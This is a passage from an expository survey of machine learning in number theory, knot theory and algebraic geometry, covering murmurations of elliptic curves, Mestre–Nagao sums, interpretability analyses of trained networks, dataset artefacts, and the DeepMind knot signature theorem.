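Curves of higher rank tend to have more solutions modulo p, which makes a_p more negative. One would therefore expect the average for rank 1 to lie below the average for rank 0 at most primes. Instead, the two averages cross repeatedly. The discoverers' 2026 account, *Murmurations*, gives these values for conductors between 200 and 400, with the curves grouped by whether their rank is even or odd:

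| Prime | 2 | 13 | 37 | 53 | 83 | 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average a_p, even rank | 0.14 | 0.77 | −0.86 | −1.48 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| Average a_p, odd rank | −0.24 | −2.26 | −0.68 | 1.51 | −0.19 | −1.79 |

The pattern depends on the size of p relative to the conductor. In this small sample, the gap between the averages is widest at p = 13, closes near 37, is widest in the other direction at 53 and closes again near 80. Dividing these values by 300, the middle of the conductor range, gives about 0.04, 0.12, 0.18 and 0.27. For conductors between 7,500 and 10,000, He and colleagues put the corresponding points at about 397, 1,151, 1,787 and 2,731. Dividing those by 8,750, the middle of that range, gives 0.05, 0.13, 0.20 and 0.31. The ratios are similar even though the two samples have no curves in common.

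The definition of the average doesn't involve machine learning, and experts later remarked that Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer could have spotted the pattern in their data from the 1950s. The classifier showed that the a_p of curves with different ranks follow different distributions, which made their averages worth plotting.

### Proofs of murmurations

Because the averages for even and odd rank nearly mirror each other, most later work combines them by averaging w·a_p. In a 2023 paper also called *Murmurations*, Nina Zubrilina proved an exact formula for this average in a family of modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions with their own coefficients. Every elliptic curve corresponds to a modular form, but most of the forms in that family do not come from elliptic curves.

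Some later theorems assumed the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where L-functions are zero, for Dirichlet L-functions. These resemble L(E, s) but have periodic coefficients. *Murmurations using Petersson trace formula* (Kuan and Lesesvre, 2025) needed the hypothesis for its theorem on another family of modular forms. That theorem now holds without the condition. The mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a computer-checked proof, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, on 20 November 2026 (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). *Murmurations of modular forms in the weight aspect* (Bober, Booker and colleagues, 2023) also assumed the hypothesis for the L-functions of modular forms, which the new proof does not cover, so its theorem remains conditional.

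Elliptic curves themselves are harder because almost no statistical results exist for curves ordered by conductor. Sawin and Sutherland (2025), in *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height*, call the prospects for even a partial result "grim". They instead order curves by height, a measure of the size of the coefficients in the equation. Under this ordering, the pattern disappears from the simple average. It returns if one first averages, for each curve, over the many primes p for which p/N lies in a fixed interval, and then averages over curves.

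Their argument also explains the waves. For a single curve, the functional equation turns a sum of w·a_n over n near uN into a sum of waves, one for each whole number k. The wave for k has height proportional to a_k/√k and follows a Bessel function (a standard oscillating function) of 4π√(ku). Averaged over all curves, a_k tends to zero unless k is a perfect square. The first wave never cancels, because a₁ is 1 for every curve. The waves depend on the square root of p/N, which fits what He and colleagues found in 2022. When they fitted curves of the form Ap^α sin(Bp^β) to their averages, they kept finding β close to 0.5.

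Sawin and Sutherland proved their theorem for sums over numbers without small prime factors, and they conjecture that a sum over primes has the same limit. Their formula agreed well with data for curves up to height 2²⁸. In *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height*, Kumar (2026) proved that a simpler version, which sums over all whole numbers, still holds on intervals that shrink as the height limit grows. Murmurations in their original form, for elliptic curves ordered by conductor, are still unproved.

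### The Mestre–Nagao sum

Long before anyone trained a classifier on them, number theorists were estimating ranks from the a_p. The Mestre–Nagao sum up to a bound B is

S(B) = (1/log B) Σ (a_p log p)/p,

where p runs over the primes up to B that do not divide the conductor. If it has a limit as B grows, the limit should be ½ − r. An informal argument for this has four steps:

1. Near s = 1, L(E, s) is roughly a constant times (s − 1)^r, so the slope of its logarithm is about r/(s − 1).
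2. L(E, s) also equals a product with one factor for each prime. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and minus its slope is Σ (a_p log p)/pˢ + Σ (a_p² − 2p)(log p)/p²ˢ, plus terms that stay bounded.
3. On average a_p² is about p, so the second of these sums behaves like −Σ (log p)/p²ˢ⁻¹, which is about −½/(s − 1).
4. Equating the two expressions for the slope gives Σ (a_p log p)/pˢ ≈ (½ − r)/(s − 1). Setting s = 1 and stopping at p = B replaces 1/(s − 1) with log B, and dividing by log B leaves ½ − r.

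The ½ therefore comes from the squares of primes, not from the curve's rational solutions. For the two example curves, S(100) is −0.90 for rank 1 and 0.23 for rank 0, while the expected limits are −0.5 and 0.5. The rank 1 curve has the lower value, as expected, but convergence is slow. If the sum for the rank 0 curve stopped at 79 instead, it would be −0.13, which has the wrong sign.

Bujanović, Kazalicki and Vlah (2025), in *Improving elliptic curve rank classification using multi-value and learned Mestre-Nagao sums*, note that a larger B does not always give better predictions, and they connect this to murmurations. Where the usual bias is reversed, additional primes push the sum the wrong way. They tried to improve the weights (log p)/p with a neural network, using 17.4 million curves with conductors up to a billion. They scored predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which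 is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The standard sum over primes up to 100,000 scored 0.712. Learned weights scored only slightly higher, at 0.728, or 0.732 if they could vary with the conductor, and Bujanović and colleagues could not find a formula for them. Giving a network two kinds of sum at eight different bounds raised the score to 0.856.

### Both patterns in convolutional networks

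In *Murmurations, Mestre-Nagao Sums, and Convolutional Neural Networks for Elliptic Curves* (2026), Bieri, Costa and colleagues looked for traces of both patterns in networks that scan the a_p with small sliding filters. They trained a separate network on each of four conductor ranges, with 37,000 to 40,000 curves per range. Given the a_p for all primes up to 10,000, the networks were 99.81% accurate for conductors below 10,000 and 98.34% accurate for those between 300,000 and 310,000.

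They then computed saliency, the slope of a rank's score with respect to each input. Early in training, the saliency for ranks 0 and 1 oscillated with p like a murmuration. Later, for conductors below 10,000, it shifted towards small primes and resembled the Mestre–Nagao weights. For the largest conductors, in networks that received primes up to the size of the conductor, the saliency oscillated throughout training.

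The early oscillation arises because, when a network's weights start near zero, the first steps of training change each weight in proportion to the difference between the class averages of its input. For ranks 0 and 1, these differences are the murmuration. Bieri and colleagues overlaid the saliency and murmuration curves for one conductor range and found a close match. Someone who had examined early saliency plots before 2022 could have discovered murmurations, but these plots reflect the start of gradient descent on this dataset and don't show how the trained network classifies curves.

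Saliency is harder to interpret for the finished network. It describes a network well only if the score is close to a weighted sum of the inputs. For a typical curve, this approximation was off by at most 2.4% of the spread between the ranks' scores in the first three rounds of training. It became much worse as training continued, and the typical error reached between 30% and 100% of the change in score it was supposed to describe. The resemblance to the Mestre–Nagao weights appears at this later stage, when saliency is least reliable.

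Bieri and colleagues also gave a trained network 500,000 artificial sequences, drawing each value independently from the theoretical distribution of a_p. When they grouped the sequences by predicted rank, the average values separated much as they do for real curves. The network could not have recognised these sequences as known curves, so it must respond to general biases in its inputs.

### One neuron in a transformer

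*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) makes a stronger claim about a different type of network. The data were 62,298 curves with conductors up to 10,000: 30,427 of rank 0 and 31,871 of rank 1. The input for each curve was its first 128 values of a_n, including those for composite n, each divided by 2√n. Konda trained 50 small transformers from different random starting points. They correctly classified an average of 98.7% of rank 0 curves and 99.5% of rank 1 curves, and any two of them agreed on about 99% of test curves. Konda then analysed the transformer whose answers were most typical.

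The second layer of this transformer has 512 neurons. Konda sorted them by how differently they responded to rank 0 and rank 1 curves, and a probe trained on the top 20 reached an AUROC of 0.992. Seventeen of these neurons were more active for rank 0 and three for rank 1. Their combined contribution towards a "rank 0" prediction averaged 9.71 on rank 0 curves and 1.19 on rank 1 curves. The network therefore recognised rank 1 mainly by the absence of evidence for rank 0.

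To find out what each neuron computed, Konda fitted its input as a weighted sum of the a_p for primes up to 127. For neuron 99, one of the best at separating the ranks, the fit explained 89% of the variance. The fitted weights put the primes in almost the same order as the Mestre–Nagao weights (Spearman correlation 0.997), and the Pearson correlation between the two sets of values was 0.952. Two more of the top five neurons had similarly high Spearman correlations, while the other two had correlations of 0.59 and 0.65. Neuron 99 was generally active on rank 0 curves and inactive on rank 1 curves, like a Mestre–Nagao sum with a threshold.

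The attention weights were a misleading guide to which primes mattered. The analysed network attended most to a₁₁ and a₁₃. Konda used activation patching, which replaced the network's activity at one input position for a rank 1 curve with activity from a rank 0 curve, and measured how far the output moved towards the rank 0 result. The largest effect came from a₃₁, which received less than 1% of the attention in the head that Konda compared, while a₁₁ was not among the top ten. Even patching a₃₁ moved the output only 3.4% of the way to the rank 0 result. The effects of the top ten positions add up to about 20%, so the evidence is spread across many inputs.

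### How much the heuristic explains

By Konda's figures, the Mestre–Nagao sum alone has an AUROC of about 0.95, while the analysed transformer reached at least 0.999. The sum puts about one in 20 pairs of curves in the wrong order, and the transformer at most one in 1,000, so the sum cannot fully explain the transformer's performance. Konda attributes the difference to the combined effect of twenty neurons with different thresholds and emphasis on different primes. But if the neurons all computed the same sum, different thresholds would add no information about the curve, so the improvement must come from the ways they depart from the heuristic. Some of it may come from composite inputs, since a₉, a₂₅ and a₂₆ were among the ten most important positions in the patching experiment and the heuristic does not use them.

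The correlations are also poor evidence that neuron 99 learned the factor log p, though they are good evidence that it gives small primes more weight. The transformer's inputs are a_p/(2√p), so a neuron that added them all with equal weight would have weights proportional to 1/√p on the a_p themselves. For the 31 primes up to 127, these weights have a Spearman correlation of 0.9996 with (log p)/p and a Pearson correlation of 0.97, both higher than the figures for neuron 99.

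It is also uncertain how much the network depends on the twenty neurons. A probe predicts rank well from them, but using the network's own output weights for the same number of neurons gives an AUROC of only 0.956. The ten neurons with the largest output weights were not among the 100 best at separating the ranks. Konda reports ablating only one of the twenty, neuron 405, which changed the output slightly. Removing all twenty would test more directly whether the network needs them.

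For conductors this small, the inputs contain almost enough information to calculate the answer. A standard formula gives

L(E, 1) = (1 + w) Σ (a_n/n) e^(−2πn/√N).

When N is 10,000, the exponential factor is about 0.0003 at n = 128, and it falls faster for smaller conductors, so the 128 inputs determine the sum closely. The functional equation also provides a test for w, because Σ a_n e^(−2πn/√N) must be exactly zero when w = −1. The first twelve terms add up to 0.206 for the example curve of rank 0 and to less than 0.0001 for the one of rank 1. A total that is clearly not zero proves that w = 1, and if L(E, 1) is also nonzero, the rank must be 0.

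Konda's transformers did not receive N, but the a_n constrain it, since the functional equation holds only for the right value. In principle, a careful calculation could therefore do better than 99% with the same inputs. The transformers may have learned part of this calculation. On rank 0 curves, a linear probe of their internal activity explained 94% of the variance in the logarithm of L(E, 1). The series for L(E, 1) also gives small primes more weight, so the profile of neuron 99 does not show which of the two known shortcuts the network approximates, or whether it combines them with something else.

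### Duplicates among the curves

Both shortcuts rest on facts about elliptic curves, but quadratic twists in databases of curves can also produce artefacts. Replacing y² with dy² in an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B, for some whole number d, gives a quadratic twist of the curve. For all but a few primes p, the twist has the same a_p as the original curve if d is a square modulo p, and the negative of that value if it is not. Training data that include a curve therefore also contain almost every a_p of its twists, up to sign.

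Babei, Shah and Kebe (2026), in *Twist Class Redundancy Drives the Prediction of Traces of Frobenius*, showed how much this matters for a related task. An earlier study had trained transformers to predict one a_p from the others for primes below 100, on curves with conductors below a million. Babei and colleagues wrote a program that looks for a twist of the test curve in the training data, copies the size of its a_p, and guesses the sign from how the signs of other twists are related. The table gives Matthews correlations, with the last column restricted to test curves that had no twist in the training data:

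| Value to predict | Twist lookup | Transformer | Transformer, no twist in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₂ | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| a₃ | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| a₉₇ | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

For a₉₇, nearly 79% of test curves had a twist in the training data, and the lookup was almost always right on those curves. It worked almost as well when the program had to identify twists from the sizes of eight other a_p, which the transformers also had. These results show only that copying from twists was possible. The drop in the last column is evidence that the transformers relied on something similar, although curves without twists in the dataset tend to have large conductors and may be harder for other reasons.

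On those curves, the transformers could still predict whether a_p was even or odd better than chance, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.38. To help others separate such effects from copying, Babei and colleagues published a dataset of curves with conductors up to ten million that includes only one curve from each family of twists.

Konda's dataset had the same weakness, and another as well, because it contained every curve in each isogeny class. About 60% of the test curves had an exact duplicate of their a_n in the training data. Konda therefore divided the test set and measured accuracy separately:

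| Test curves | Share of test set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Isogenous curve in training | 60.4% | 99.7% |
| Probable twist in training, but no isogenous curve | 23.5% | 98.9% |
| Neither | 16.1% | 98.9% |

Accuracy barely changed, so the transformers did not depend on finding relatives of the test curves. Twists would not have helped them much anyway, because a curve and its twist often have different ranks. A lookup that predicted the most common rank among a test curve's probable twists was right 50.4% of the time.

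## Knot invariants: from influence scores to a formula, a theorem and some false leads

Researchers found murmurations when they averaged the inputs of a classifier that had worked surprisingly well. In knot theory, two groups instead analyzed their trained networks, using attribution to find the inputs that mattered most to the output, and then looked for a formula that used only those inputs. One group found an accurate approximation but no proof, while the other proved a theorem after giving up two conjectures.

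### Jones polynomial, volume and signature

A knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, like a tangled string with its ends joined. Two loops are the same knot if you can deform one into the other without cutting the string or passing it through itself. The simplest examples are the unknot (a plain circle), the trefoil (three crossings) and the figure-eight knot (four crossings). Every knot has infinitely many drawings, so mathematicians tell knots apart using invariants, which are properties that stay the same however a knot is drawn.

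The Jones polynomial is an invariant that can be calculated from the crossings in a drawing of the knot. Its coefficients are integers, and it may include negative powers of q. For the trefoil it is q + q³ − q⁴, and for the figure-eight knot it is q² − q + 1 − q⁻¹ + q⁻².

The hyperbolic volume of a knot is the volume of the space around it. For most knots, this space has a hyperbolic geometry, in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180°. A theorem shows that each knot has at most one such geometry, so the volume is an invariant. The figure-eight knot has volume 2.03.

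The signature is an even whole number. To calculate it, a mathematician takes a surface whose edge is the knot and writes down a matrix describing how loops on the surface twist around each other. The signature is the number of positive eigenvalues of this matrix minus the number of negative ones, plus a correction for how the edge of the surface winds around the knot.

The Jones polynomial and the signature are algebraic invariants, while the volume is geometric, and mathematicians know few connections between the two kinds. One proposed connection, the volume conjecture, involves an infinite family of polynomials Jₙ, where J₂ is the Jones polynomial. It predicts that 2π log|Jₙ(e^(2πi/n))|/n approaches the volume as n grows.

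### A formula for the volume

In *Deep Learning the Hyperbolic Volume of a Knot*, Jejjala, Kar and Parrikar (2019) trained a network to predict the volume from the ordinary Jones polynomial instead of the infinite family. It reached 97.6% accuracy (an average error of about 2.4%) after training on a tenth of the data. In *Disentangling a Deep Learned Volume Formula*, Craven, Jejjala and Kar (2020) tried to find out what function such a network computes. They had reason to expect a simple one, because a network with two hidden layers of only five units each still reached about 96% accuracy.

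They first replaced the coefficients in the network's input with the polynomial's values at roots of unity, which are evenly spaced points q = e^(iθ) on the unit circle. They trained a separate network for each set of roots, from the fifth to the 22nd. They then applied layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that starts with a score of 1 at the output and works backwards. At each step it divides a unit's score among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions, until the whole score has reached the inputs.

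With the fifth roots, the scores singled out θ = 144°. A network that received only this value had an error of 3.8%, compared with 3.48% for all the fifth roots. Keeping only the absolute value of that complex number made no difference. With the eighth roots, the scores singled out 135° and 180°. When Craven and colleagues plotted the volume against the absolute value at 144° or 135°, the points followed a shifted logarithm. They fitted a curve of that shape to all 1.7 million hyperbolic knots with up to 16 crossings, and for 135° they obtained

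volume ≈ 6.20 log(|J(e^(3πi/4))| + 6.77) − 0.94,

where the logarithm is natural. The average errors were:

| Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| The mean volume for every knot | 11.97% |
| Fitted logarithm at 180° | 6.16% |
| Fitted logarithm at 144° | 3.33% |
| Fitted logarithm at 135° | 2.86% |

The formula is therefore almost as accurate as a network that receives the whole polynomial. *Narrowing the Gap between Combinatorial and Hyperbolic Knot Invariants via Deep Learning* (2022) calls the formula's simplicity remarkable compared with the volume conjecture, which needs infinitely many polynomials. The mathematician Nathan Dunfield had already noticed that log|J(−1)| roughly tracks the volume of many knots, so the logarithm was not new. The relevance scores contributed a better point at which to evaluate the polynomial. A search without any network would also have found it. When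 Craven and colleagues refitted the curve at every angle from 0° to 180°, the best angle was about 132°, with an error of 2.83%.

The scores could also be misleading. In four of the eighteen networks they singled out 120°, where the Jones polynomial of every knot equals 1. (At that angle q³ = 1, so the trefoil's polynomial is q + q³ − q⁴ = q + 1 − q = 1.) An input that is the same for every knot cannot help to tell knots apart, but it can still score highly because layer-wise relevance propagation measures how much an input adds to the output, and a constant can add a lot.

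Craven and colleagues conclude that they have "more or less successfully reverse engineered" the network's function. They point out that cyclically shifting all the polynomial's coefficients did not affect the network's performance, which is consistent with the network computing a function of the absolute value alone. The evidence that the formula is faithful to the network is indirect, because they compared average errors and did not check whether the two err on the same knots.

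No formula of this kind can be exact, because knots with the same Jones polynomial can have different volumes, which typically differ by about 3%. No theorem limits the error either. The smallest volume the formula can produce is 10.9, when the Jones value is zero, so it fails badly on simple knots. For the figure-eight knot, |J| is 2.41 and the formula gives 12.8 instead of 2.03. Such failures have little effect on the average error because about 82% of the knots in the data have exactly 16 crossings.

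### Train, attribute, conjecture

Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), a team that included researchers from the AI company DeepMind and mathematicians from Oxford and Sydney, turned this way of working into a general method in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*. A mathematician first suspects that one set of quantities determines another, and a computer generates many examples. If a network trained on them predicts new examples better than chance, a relation probably exists. Attribution then suggests which inputs matter. The mathematician uses these to propose a formula, tests it, and repeats the process if the formula fails.

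They illustrate this with Euler's formula for solids with flat faces. Suppose the inputs are a solid's number of vertices, number of edges, volume and surface area, and the target is its number of faces. Attribution should give high scores only to the numbers of vertices and edges, and someone looking at those two might notice that faces = edges − vertices + 2. A cube, for example, has 12 − 8 + 2 = 6 faces.

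The team suspected that a knot's hyperbolic geometry was related to its signature. They gave a network about a dozen geometric invariants and trained it to choose among the possible signatures. On new random knots it was right 78% of the time, against a baseline of 25%. When it was wrong, it was off by 2, the smallest possible error because signatures are even.

The score for an input xᵢ was |∂L/∂xᵢ|, which measures how steeply the loss L changes with that input, averaged over the dataset. Three inputs had high scores, and a new network given only those three was as accurate as the original.

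All three inputs describe the region close to the knot. The surface of a tube around the knot is a torus, and in the hyperbolic geometry this torus can be flat, so it unfolds into a parallelogram when cut open. One side, the longitude, runs along the knot and has length λ. The other, the meridian, goes once around the tube. If the longitude lies along the real axis, a complex number μ gives the meridian's length and direction. The three inputs were λ and the real and imaginary parts of μ.

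The mathematicians combined them into a new invariant, the natural slope:

slope = Re(λ/μ) = λ Re(μ)/|μ|².

To picture it, imagine leaving the meridian at a right angle and walking straight along the tube until you meet the meridian again. You have travelled one longitude minus some number of meridians, and that number is the slope. It is zero if the parallelogram is a rectangle. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, give two examples:

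| Knot | λ | μ | Slope | Twice the signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6₁ | 3.93 | 0.72 + 1.02i | 1.83 | 0 |
| 12a52 | 27.72 | −1.28 + 0.51i | −18.61 | −16 |

The slope is close to twice the signature. A linear model that used only the slope predicted the signature as well as the original network had, with both reaching 78%.

### Two failed conjectures and a theorem

The first conjecture was that constants c₁ and c₂ exist such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

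|2 × signature − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂.

Several large datasets supported it. The mathematicians then suspected that certain braided knots might break it, generated about 36,000 of them, and found counterexamples.

Their proof paper explains how this happens. It adds q full twists to three strands of a knot that run in the same direction. For large q, the slope falls by about 9q and twice the signature falls by about 8q, so the gap between them grows by about q. The volume stays below a fixed limit for all q, so the conjecture fails for any choice of constants.

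Heavy twisting does change another invariant, the injectivity radius. This is the largest radius at which a ball around any point, outside the region next to the knot, does not run into itself. Twisting creates a very short closed path in the space, which makes the radius small. The theorem that the team finally proved uses this quantity. There is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

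|2 × signature − slope| < c × volume/(injectivity radius)³.

The proof does not use the network. It divides the space around the knot into tetrahedra, whose number is at most a constant times volume/(injectivity radius)³. From these it builds a surface with the knot as its edge, chosen so that the edge winds n times around the knot, where n is the even number nearest the slope. The signature equals n/2 plus a contribution from the surface's matrix, by an older theorem of Gordon and Litherland. That contribution is at most the size of the matrix, and the number of tetrahedra limits that size. The signature is therefore close to n/2, which is close to half the slope.

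The largest value of c that any knot in the data required was 0.234, and Davies and colleagues conjecture that 0.3 is always enough. A second theorem avoids the injectivity radius by adding a correction for each short closed path that links the knot an odd number of times.

Another conjecture failed in a similar way. An early plot suggested that when the signature is large compared with the square root of the volume, it has the same sign as Re(μ), and therefore as the slope. The counterexample has two twisted regions. In one, two strands receive 17q twists, which changes the slope by −68q and the signature by −34q. In the other, three strands receive 8q twists in the opposite direction, which changes the slope by +72q and the signature by +32q. The slope ends up near 4q and the signature near −2q, so their signs differ. Davies and colleagues now conjecture only that the signs agree for almost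 all knots with many crossings.

These failures were hard to see in the original data because heavily twisted knots are rare in random samples. Such knots barely affect a network's accuracy, but one family of them is enough to refute a statement about every knot. The theorem also doesn't give a rule for computing signatures. For the knot 12a52, half the slope is −9.3, and rounding it to the nearest even number gives −10, but the signature is −8.

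### Whether the network was needed

In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, Davis (2021) divides the knot project into eleven steps and finds that only two used machine learning. Training the network showed that a relation existed, and attribution reduced the list of inputs to three. The mathematicians chose the inputs, invented the slope, wrote both versions of the bound, guessed where counterexamples might lie, and proved the theorem. Finding that the signature is about half the slope took only linear regression.

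Davis, a computer scientist, also argues that deep learning was the wrong tool. Neural networks do best with images or text, which have thousands of inputs and no small group that determines the answer. The knot problem had about twelve inputs, three of which mattered, and millions of examples. Davis thinks conventional statistics or a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, would have suited it better than a network with 200,000 parameters. Davis thinks the network played a much larger role in the paper's other result, on Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials. Davis also objects to the phrase "guiding intuition", because learning that a pattern holds 78% of the time does not give a mathematician an intuitive grasp of it.

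The proof paper partly supports Davis. It describes initial scatter plots of various pairs of invariants, in which the strongest and most surprising correlation was between the signature and Re(μ). Anyone who made that plot would have found one of the three inputs without using attribution.

The other two, λ and Im(μ), would have been harder to find with the simplest statistics. Reflecting a knot in a mirror reverses the signs of its signature and Re(μ) but leaves λ and Im(μ) unchanged. If both mirror images are equally likely to appear in the data, neither λ nor Im(μ) has any linear correlation with the signature, and a linear regression on the raw inputs would give them no weight. The attribution scores could detect them because the scores measure how an input affects the loss in combination with the others. A support vector machine that allows for such combinations might have done the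 same, but Davis did not run one.

Other mathematicians valued the work more highly, although they were not answering Davis. TechTalks' *DeepMind's AI can untangle knots. But does it guide human intuition?* (2021) repeats comments that two of them made to *Nature*. The knot theorist Mark Brittenham thought the method was new in its ability to find surprising connections. Adam Zsolt Wagner, who has also applied machine learning to mathematics, said that without such a tool a mathematician might spend weeks or months trying to prove something false. Geordie Williamson, a member of the original team, later took a similar view in *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023), arguing that deep learning helps most with the intuitive parts of mathematics, such as spotting patterns and deciding where counterexamples might lie.

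Wagner's point is easier to defend for the slope than for the bound. Once a linear model on the slope had matched the network, the team had reason to stop looking for other inputs and start on a proof. But it took experts who knew which knots to try, rather than the network, to show that their first bound was false.

### The same data with a much smaller network

Later work confirmed that the problem does not need a large network. In an ordinary network, each unit applies a fixed function to a weighted sum of its inputs. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network instead learns a separate curve for every connection, and its units only add the results. Researchers can plot each curve and try to replace it with a familiar function, which is a form of symbolic regression.

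*KAN* (2024), which introduced these networks, trained one to predict a knot's signature from 17 numbers describing the knot. The network had a single hidden unit, with 17 curves leading into it and 14 leading out, one for each possible signature. It reached 81.6% accuracy and relied mainly on the real and imaginary parts of μ. *CVKAN* (2025) repeated the experiment with a 527-parameter network of the same shape and reached 83.5%.

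These scores support Davis's claim that 200,000 parameters were unnecessary. They also suggest that the slope leaves out some of the geometric information about the signature, since a model that uses only the slope scored only 78%. The comparison is rough because the studies did not use identical inputs and data.

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks can also search without a chosen target. In this mode, the network receives all 18 quantities, including the signature, and looks for groups that depend on each other. *Singularity Formation* (2026) reports that the network rediscovered the signature relation, along with other known relations. This search did not require anyone to suspect the signature first, as the original team had to, but it was still a test with a known answer.

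### Telling knots apart by their shape

The signature network received only invariants, so the way a particular loop bent could not affect its answer. Other classifiers identify the knot from the loop itself, given as a list of points in space. Several have reported accuracies above 99%, but *Shortcut learning in geometric knot classification* (Mihajlovic and Michieletto, 2026) found that these classifiers rely on dataset artefacts.

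The training loops usually come from simulations of polymers, in which physical forces keep each loop close to a few typical shapes. If the unknots in such a dataset were all smaller than the trefoils, a network could classify them by size, although stretching a loop does not change its knot type. A less obvious cue is writhe, the sum of a loop's crossings, each counted as +1 or −1, averaged over all viewing directions. Bending or coiling a loop changes its writhe but not its knot type.

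Mihajlovic and Michieletto used mutual information to measure how much each of these features reveals about the label. With two equally common classes, the score runs from 0, when the feature reveals nothing about the label, to 0.69, when it determines the label completely. For simulated unknots and trefoils at the usual temperature, the sum of distances between points, a measure of size, scored 0.65. Total writhe scored 0.69, so it was enough to identify nearly every loop.

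They then wrote a program, GEOKNOT, that generates loops with a wide range of shapes for each knot. In its data, none of the features scored above 0.05. They trained separate networks on each dataset, using as input either the coordinates, a matrix of the writhe between each pair of segments, or only the shape features:

| Training and test data | Coordinates | Writhe matrix | Shape features only |
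|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, usual temperature | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Simulation, high temperature | 99.9% | 96.7% | 83.1% |
| GEOKNOT | 49.9% | 67.2% | 62.3% |

The first row shows only that networks could have used the shape features, but other tests are better evidence that they did. Networks trained on simulated loops scored about 50% on GEOKNOT with coordinates and 70% with writhe matrices. Three published classifiers, including the one from *Geometric learning of knot topology*, fell from at least 96.7% on the simulated loops to 52.3%, 31.6% and 14.4%.

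In the most direct test, Mihajlovic and Michieletto gradually smoothed unknots that the networks had misclassified as trefoils, without changing the knot type. In both examples they show, the classification switched to "unknot" when the total writhe fell below about 3. A classifier that computed an invariant would have given the same answer throughout.

The poor results of networks trained on GEOKNOT are harder to interpret. The data contained enough information to distinguish the two knots, because a formula that sums products of entries in the writhe matrix did so with 98.3% accuracy. The formula approximates a Vassiliev invariant, one of a family of known knot invariants. But the networks had only about 1,600 training examples, and more data or a different design might have helped. Mihajlovic and Michieletto also stress that the published classifiers remain useful for real polymers, whose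 shapes obey the same physical constraints as those in the simulations.

### An invariant that is almost always enough

A classifier that uses a genuine invariant can still be much less capable than its accuracy suggests. *Knots, black holes, databases, and birthdays* (Olivares-Sánchez, Vázquez Gordillo and colleagues, 2026) considers the task of deciding whether two drawings show the same knot. Its example of an invariant is the determinant, |J(−1)|, a positive whole number that is 1 for the unknot, 3 for the trefoil and 5 for the figure-eight knot.

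Consider a rule that answers "same" whenever two determinants are equal. It is always right about drawings of the same knot. It is wrong about different knots only if their determinants happen to agree, and they prove that this is rare for random drawings with many crossings. The argument has four steps:

1. Almost every random drawing with n crossings contains many separate places, at least a fixed fraction of n, where three crossings can form a small trefoil within the larger knot.
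2. Each crossing is equally likely to go over or under, and two of the eight combinations at such a place produce a trefoil, so each place has a 1/4 chance.
3. Every trefoil multiplies the determinant by 3. The number of times 3 divides the determinant therefore includes a count of successes in many independent trials.
4. No single value of such a count has a probability above a constant divided by √n, so no single determinant does either.

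Two independent random drawings therefore have equal determinants with probability O(n^(−1/2)), that is, at most a constant divided by √n. If the test contains equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, the rule's balanced accuracy is 1 − O(n^(−1/2)). For instance, if 1% of the non-matching pairs share a determinant, the rule scores 99.5%.

Yet the rule cannot separate two knots with the same determinant. The Conway knot, with 11 crossings, has determinant 1, so the rule identifies it as the unknot. The determinant is a known shortcut, not an artefact, because unequal determinants prove that two knots differ. New random drawings would therefore not reveal that a classifier had learned only this rule. Olivares-Sánchez and colleagues did not test trained classifiers, but they cite work by Halverson and Ruehle in which the quantities networks learned correlated strongly with the matrix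 used to compute determinants.

As a remedy, they propose testing a classifier only on pairs of different knots that share a chosen invariant, and measuring how often it correctly answers "different". The determinant rule scores 0% on pairs with equal determinants. But a classifier that always answers "different" scores 100%, so they recommend also reporting accuracy on pairs that represent the same knot. One can repeat the test with stronger invariants, for example on pairs that share both the Alexander and Jones polynomials, such as the Conway knot and the related Kinoshita–Terasaka knot. Success on pairs like these would show that the classifier uses information beyond the shared invariants, though not what that information is.

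Test pairs are easier to collect than their rarity suggests, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of drawings. A thousand random drawings form 499,500 pairs. If 1% of these share a determinant, that leaves about 5,000 pairs in which to check whether the two knots are different.

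## Algebra and geometry: formulas found after a prediction succeeded

The theorem about knot signatures began with a network that predicted better than chance. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers in algebra and geometry reported several results that began in a similar way. In some cases the model's accuracy only encouraged people to look for a rule, while in others the model was so simple that its parameters were the rule. People also derived important parts of the results without using anything from inside a model.

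### Counting polynomials on a surface

A line bundle attaches a line to every point of a shape, and the lines may twist from place to place. String theorists need the dimensions of the bundle's cohomology groups, which help determine the particles in a model. General methods for calculating these dimensions can be slow. On a given shape, a short list of whole numbers labels each line bundle, so the task is to predict a dimension from those numbers.

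One of the simplest shapes is dP₁, a surface made by replacing one point of the projective plane with a line. Two whole numbers, k₀ and k₁, label its line bundles. The first dimension, h⁰, is the number of independent polynomials in x and y of degree at most k₀. If k₁ is negative, the polynomials must have no terms of degree below −k₁. For k₀ = 4 and k₁ = −2, there are 15 terms of degree up to 4, and the condition rules out three of them (1, x and y), so h⁰ is 12.

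Suppose a researcher has the computed values but not this description. For k₀ = 4 they are:

| k₁ | −6 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h⁰ | 0 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 12 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Second difference | 0 | 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

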